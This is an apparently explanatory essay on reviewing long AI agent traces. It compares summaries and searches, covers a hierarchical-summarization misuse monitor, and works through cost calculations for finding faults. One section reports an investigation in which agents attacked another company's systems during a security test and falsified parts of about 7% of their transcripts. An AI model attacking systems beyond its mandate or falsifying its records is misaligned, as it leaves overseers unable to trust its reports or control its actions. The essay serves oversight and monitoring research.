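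Using two markers also lets a reviewer estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose that, over a set of runs, one model marks 30 real errors and the other marks 24, with 18 in common. The second model has then found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all errors, its 24 imply a total of 40. Together the two models found 36, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the models miss errors independently. Real models tend to catch and miss the same errors, so the true number remaining would be higher.

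A stricter check would be to have some annotators read a random sample of the runs without marks, then compare the faults they find with those found by annotators who had the marks. The difference would show how much the marks steered people. Until someone does this, an annotator's agreement with the marks she started from is weak evidence that they include every fault.

### Summaries in the monitoring of computer use

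Companies already use models to do the first reading when they monitor how people use AI. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. The aim is to catch users committing spam or fraud rather than to find faults in the agent, but the reading problem is similar.

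A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing typical interactions and assigning a level of harm. That level determines whether a person will look at the report.

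This is overview first, with details on demand, and its purpose justifies that order. Clicking a button on a website once is harmless, but doing it ten thousand times may be fraud, so only a view of the whole can reveal a click farm. Sumers and colleagues also wanted to find kinds of harm that nobody had listed in advance. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't mentioned them.

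The team checked the individual summaries against the original records. Reviewers rated 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether harm had occurred. Both figures include summaries rated "mostly" accurate or complete, which had minor flaws. A rater who didn't know the folders in the tidying run could easily miss the error in "cleaned up old data" or class it as minor.

For the reports on whole users, the reviewer read the report first. If she agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, she read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. A trace viewer could usefully borrow the random sample, because it shows the reviewer something the model didn't choose. Sampling works best for finding a pattern. A sample of 10 from a user's 200 interactions will almost certainly include some fraudulent ones if half are fraudulent, but if only one is, the chance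 of including it is 5%.

Reviewers did not read the original records when a report raised no concern. Sumers and colleagues say that having people read unflagged traffic would raise privacy concerns and be impractical at that scale. They measured the system's precision and recall against the reviewers' judgments, but those judgments would also miss any harm that the summary left out. A reviewer of a company's own agent runs has fewer privacy constraints and can read some of the runs that the model did not flag.

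### How investigators read the logs of an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually frank account of reading logs too large for people to read.

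The reviewers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Because of the scale, they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which would come to about $300 per transcript if all of it had gone to reading transcripts. Even this much model access didn't make up for the shortage of human reading time.

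To build an overview, the investigators had software sort the messages into categories, then plotted how many of each kind the agents sent per hour. The software was especially bad at telling two of the categories apart, so the investigators merged them. Merging made the chart more reliable, but the chart no longer showed the two categories separately.

For other questions, they sampled at random. To find out how far one agent's assignments had spread through the group, they picked 30 agent runs and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. A sample of that size puts the true share between about 17% and 48%. The estimate is imprecise, but its margin of error is known. A search for the most striking examples would give no such margin, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing striking happened.

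Missing and falsified records also limited what any search could find. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A small fraction of the agents' relevant communication was still missing, and Wijk and colleagues say that finding all the relevant activity in the rest is "not trivial". Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so a search for a particular action could return a step that never happened as written. When agents may have altered a trace, a reviewer should compare it with evidence they couldn't edit, such as the disk or another system's logs.

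OpenAI published its own report, which drew in part on this investigation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task, so the two reports are not independent readings of the same logs.

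## Reading time and missed faults: a worked calculation

The investigators at OpenAI had more transcripts than they could read and had to choose among them. A reviewer with one 400-step run faces a smaller version of that choice, because any part she skips may contain the fault. Whether she is better off starting with a summary or a search depends on how long the reading takes and how often the steps she reads include the faulty one. No study has measured both quantities for the two methods on the same runs. A calculation with invented numbers can still show which quantities matter and how much each would have to change to reverse the result.

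Researchers who study search engines reason in a similar way. *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (2022) describes a model by Azzopardi in which each query has one cost, each result the user assesses has another, and the user wants to find a certain amount of useful material at the lowest total cost. Researchers usually measure cost by time, which *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls a "reasonable and pragmatic proxy".

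### The basic calculation

All inputs here are illustrative. The run has 400 steps in 20 segments of 20. A summary line takes 5 seconds to read and a full step takes 20 seconds. One step is faulty, and the reviewer recognizes the fault if she reads that step in full.

If she starts from the overview, she reads 20 lines and opens the two segments that look most suspicious. The chance that the faulty step is in one of them is q = 0.5. If she starts from a search, she reads 10 hits, each with the steps before and after it. The chance that the faulty step is among those 30 steps is r = 0.6.

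Overview: 20 × 5 + 2 × 20 × 20 = 900 seconds

Search: 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 seconds

Whole run: 400 × 20 = 8,000 seconds

Faults found per hour = 3,600 × chance of finding the fault ÷ seconds spent

The last column of the table assumes that 10% of runs contain a fault.

| | Seconds | Chance of finding the fault | Faults found per hour on faulty runs | Chance that a fault remains after a clean review |
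|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 8,000 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Overview | 900 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| Search | 600 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.3% |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 1,500 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2% |
| Both, if the search finds everything the overview does | 1,500 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.3% |

With these inputs, a reviewer who starts with a search finds more faults per hour than one who starts with the overview. The rates are equal when r = q × 600 / 900 = 0.33, so the reviewer who searches could miss two faults in three and still match the other. But the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study found only about 20% of the relevant documents. A reviewer whose searches found the same share of faults would find 1.2 per hour, fewer than with the overview.

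The values used for q and r assume that the reviewer has a useful guide to what to read. Two segments chosen at random would contain the faulty step 10% of the time, and 30 steps chosen at random would contain it 7.5% of the time.

The last column is easiest to follow with 1,000 runs, of which 100 are faulty. The overview exposes 50 of those and leaves 950 runs that look clean, and 50 of the 950 are faulty, or 5.3%. In general, if p is the share of faulty runs and d is the chance of finding the fault, the chance that one remains is

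p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The table also shows that the best step after a clean search depends on whether the reviewer wants to find many faults per hour or be sure of one run. A clean search lowers the chance of a fault to 4.3%. Reading the overview of the same run would then take 900 seconds and have a 2.1% chance of finding something, while searching the next run would take 600 seconds and have a 6% chance. A reviewer with a long queue of routine runs therefore finds more faults by moving on. If she has a single run whose mistakes would be serious, spending the extra 15 minutes on the overview cuts the remaining risk by about half, provided that the two methods miss faults independently.

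### When the summary and the search miss the same faults

That condition is strong. The chance that both methods miss a fault is (1 − q)(1 − r) + c, where c measures how much they tend to miss the same faults. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the reviewer finds 80% of the faults if the misses are independent (c = 0). But c can range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the reviewer could find between 60% and 100%.

The formula comes from Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. In their model, each method is more likely to miss some faults than others, and c is the covariance between the two methods' chances of missing each fault. Suppose half of all faults are conspicuous, like a deletion, and half are inconspicuous, like a wrong value in a settings file. The overview finds 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and the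 search finds 90% and 30%. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but together the two methods miss 2% of the conspicuous faults and 56% of the others, so they find 71% of all faults. If the search instead found 30% of the conspicuous faults and 90% of the inconspicuous ones, the two together would find 89%.

Littlewood and colleagues estimated c from an experiment on railway signalling programs. To find eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 students checked the code and 36 tested it. In the second program, the checkers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%. If their misses were independent, a checker and a tester would together miss 21.7% of the faults, but the miss rates for the individual faults gave 17.9%. The two methods had different weaknesses. For example, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while checkers missed it only 15% of the time. In the first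 program, the misses were almost exactly independent.

Repeating one method worked less well. Across both programs, two checkers would together miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with 18.1% if their misses were independent. A fault that one checker misses is probably hard for the next checker too. Likewise, adding a second summary to the first should catch fewer new faults than adding a search, if the search is about as good at finding faults and tends to miss different ones.

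Whether search misses different faults from the summary depends on how the tool works. If one language model both writes the summary and decides which steps match a query, it may leave a deletion it considers routine out of both the summary and the search results. Using a separate model for each task may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models substantially agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

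Voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A reviewer who opens every step that either the summary or the search points to still sees a fault that only one of them finds, but has to read more. These percentages don't give a value for c, because they describe how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer, while c depends on how often two methods miss the same fault.

The reviewer can also create a shared blind spot by taking her search words from the summary. If the summary leaves out a deletion, she has no reason to look for it. She can avoid this by listing the commands to search for before she opens the run, and a plain text search for them doesn't rely on a model's judgment. Neither precaution helps if the trace doesn't record what a script did.

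### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input and leaves the others as they were. The figures are faults found per hour on faulty runs.

| Change | Overview | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 steps, still 10 hits | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 steps, 100 hits | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Summary too vague to guide her | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Three faults per run | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| Fault visible only from two distant steps | 1.0 | 2.2 |
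| 15% of faults are omissions that no query hits | 2.0 | 3.1 |

A longer run makes either the summary or its segments longer. With 4,000 steps and segments of the same length, the reviewer has 200 summary lines to read before she opens anything. If the summary stays at 20 lines, each segment has 200 steps, and opening two takes 8,000 seconds. Search stays fast only if the number of hits doesn't grow with the run. A tidying job ten times as long would probably contain about ten times as many deletions, and reading 100 hits takes 6,000 seconds, which even perfect recall wouldn't make up for.

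Short runs need neither method. The failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had a median of 27 steps. At 20 seconds per step, reading all 27 takes 540 seconds, which is less than the search takes.

With segments of 8 steps instead of 20, the reviewer of the 400-step run would read 50 lines and 16 full steps in 570 seconds. If q stayed at 0.5, she would find 3.2 faults per hour with the overview, almost as many as with the search. But q could rise because the lines she chooses from would be more specific, or fall because the two segments she opens would contain fewer steps.

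If the summary is too vague to guide her, q falls to 0.1, the same as if she opened two segments at random. She would then do slightly worse than someone reading the run from the beginning, because she spends 100 seconds on the summary. q would have to reach 0.9 for the overview to match the search.

Runs often contain several faults. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators asked to mark every error in 148 traces found 841, or 5.68 per trace. Annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* marked 381 faulty steps in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps, more than one step in four. If a run has three independent faults, a reviewer finds at least one 88% of the time with the overview and 94% with the search, but she finds all three only 13% and 22% of the time. A reviewer who stops at the first fault she finds will therefore usually miss others. Real errors are less independent, since one mistake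 often causes the next, and many are trivial. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors in *TRAIL*.

Some faults are visible only when the reader compares two steps. In the tidying run, the missing "_old" at step 112 is easier to recognize if the reader knows what happened at step 287. If she has to read both steps, and her chances of reading each are independent, the overview succeeds 25% of the time and the search 36%. Using both succeeds 64% of the time, since she may find one step with each. If the viewer links the two steps, finding either one leads to the other, and the search alone succeeds 84% of the time.

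Distances like this are common. At the median gap that Wang and colleagues found, a fault and its symptom would be 268 steps apart in this example. They excluded seven traces of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that nobody reads those in one pass, so the gap in the longest runs is unknown. They also found that in 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Each piece of evidence gives the reviewer another chance to notice the problem.

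The 15% in the last row is the share of decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues traced to an agent ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, rounded from 14.9%. Not all of these errors are omissions, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common omissions are. At that share, the search would still be ahead of the overview, and the two would be level only if 44% of all faults were omissions. But when the possible fault is an omission, a clean search gives the reviewer no evidence either way, and the chance of a fault stays at 10%.

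Language models have trouble with omissions too. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models notice deleted text when given both versions of a document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that their scores were 86 to 99.5% for insertions and fell by an average of 56.9% for deletions. The documents had only about 5,000 tokens, far fewer than most long traces. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the beginnings of runs and judge whether the runs had already failed. It recognized 3% of the failures caused by an ignored requirement when it knew only the task's name, and 22% when it also had the requirements.

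The reviewer can get around this by searching for each thing the agent was supposed to do. If a search for "backup" returns no steps, the agent may have skipped the backup. The per-fact check in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* works the same way. In one example, a judge reading a clinical note as a whole passed it, but the per-fact check identified a missing fact.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

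The reading times have the best support. In *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021), people took 6.3 seconds to judge a search snippet and 17.0 seconds to judge a web page, close to the 5 and 20 seconds assumed here. The calculation leaves out the time to issue a query, which was 29.3 seconds in the same study. Including one query lowers the search's rate from 3.6 to 3.4 faults per hour, and ten queries for ten requirements would take almost five minutes.

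But those people were judging whether a page was relevant, which is easier than judging whether a step was right. The annotators for *TRAIL* took 40 minutes per software trace, and the traces averaged 33 operations. That is about 74 seconds per operation, although they also had to record the type, evidence and impact of every error. At 74 seconds per full step, a reviewer finds 0.6 faults per hour starting from the overview and 1.0 starting from search. The break-even recall rises only from 0.33 to 0.36, because slower reading slows both methods about equally.

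Nobody has measured q, r or c for people reviewing agent runs. The 10% share of faulty runs is also a guess, and it depends on what counts as a fault. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so the share would be much higher if every error counted as a fault.

The assumption that she recognizes a fault on sight is certainly too generous, given how many wrong answers got past people in the user studies. If she recognized only half of the faults she read, the break-even recall would stay at 0.33, because the change affects both methods equally. But she should be less confident that a run is sound when she finds no fault. The chance that it still has one would be 7.2% after a search and 5.3% after reading the whole run. The overview also left a 5.3% chance under the earlier assumption that she recognized every fault she read.

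Published localization scores should not be used for r, because they measure how well a model's answers match a set of labels, whereas r is the chance that 30 steps chosen by a person's query include the fault. In *TRAIL*, a 2025 test, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6% at locating errors in the web-research traces and 23.8% in the software traces. The search would beat the overview if r were 54.6% but lose to it if r were 23.8%.

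Another difficulty is that the labels can miss the same faults the models miss. In the corpus that Jin and colleagues built, a vote of three language models decided 1,112 of the 1,496 labels, and people decided the other 384. Scoring models against such labels can't reveal the shared misses that c is meant to capture.

An experiment like the one on railway programs could measure the three missing numbers, q, r and c. Researchers would plant known faults in real runs, give some reviewers the summary and others the search box, and record which steps each person opened and which faults they reported. They could then calculate all three numbers from the miss rates for each fault, and nobody would have to use both tools on the same run.
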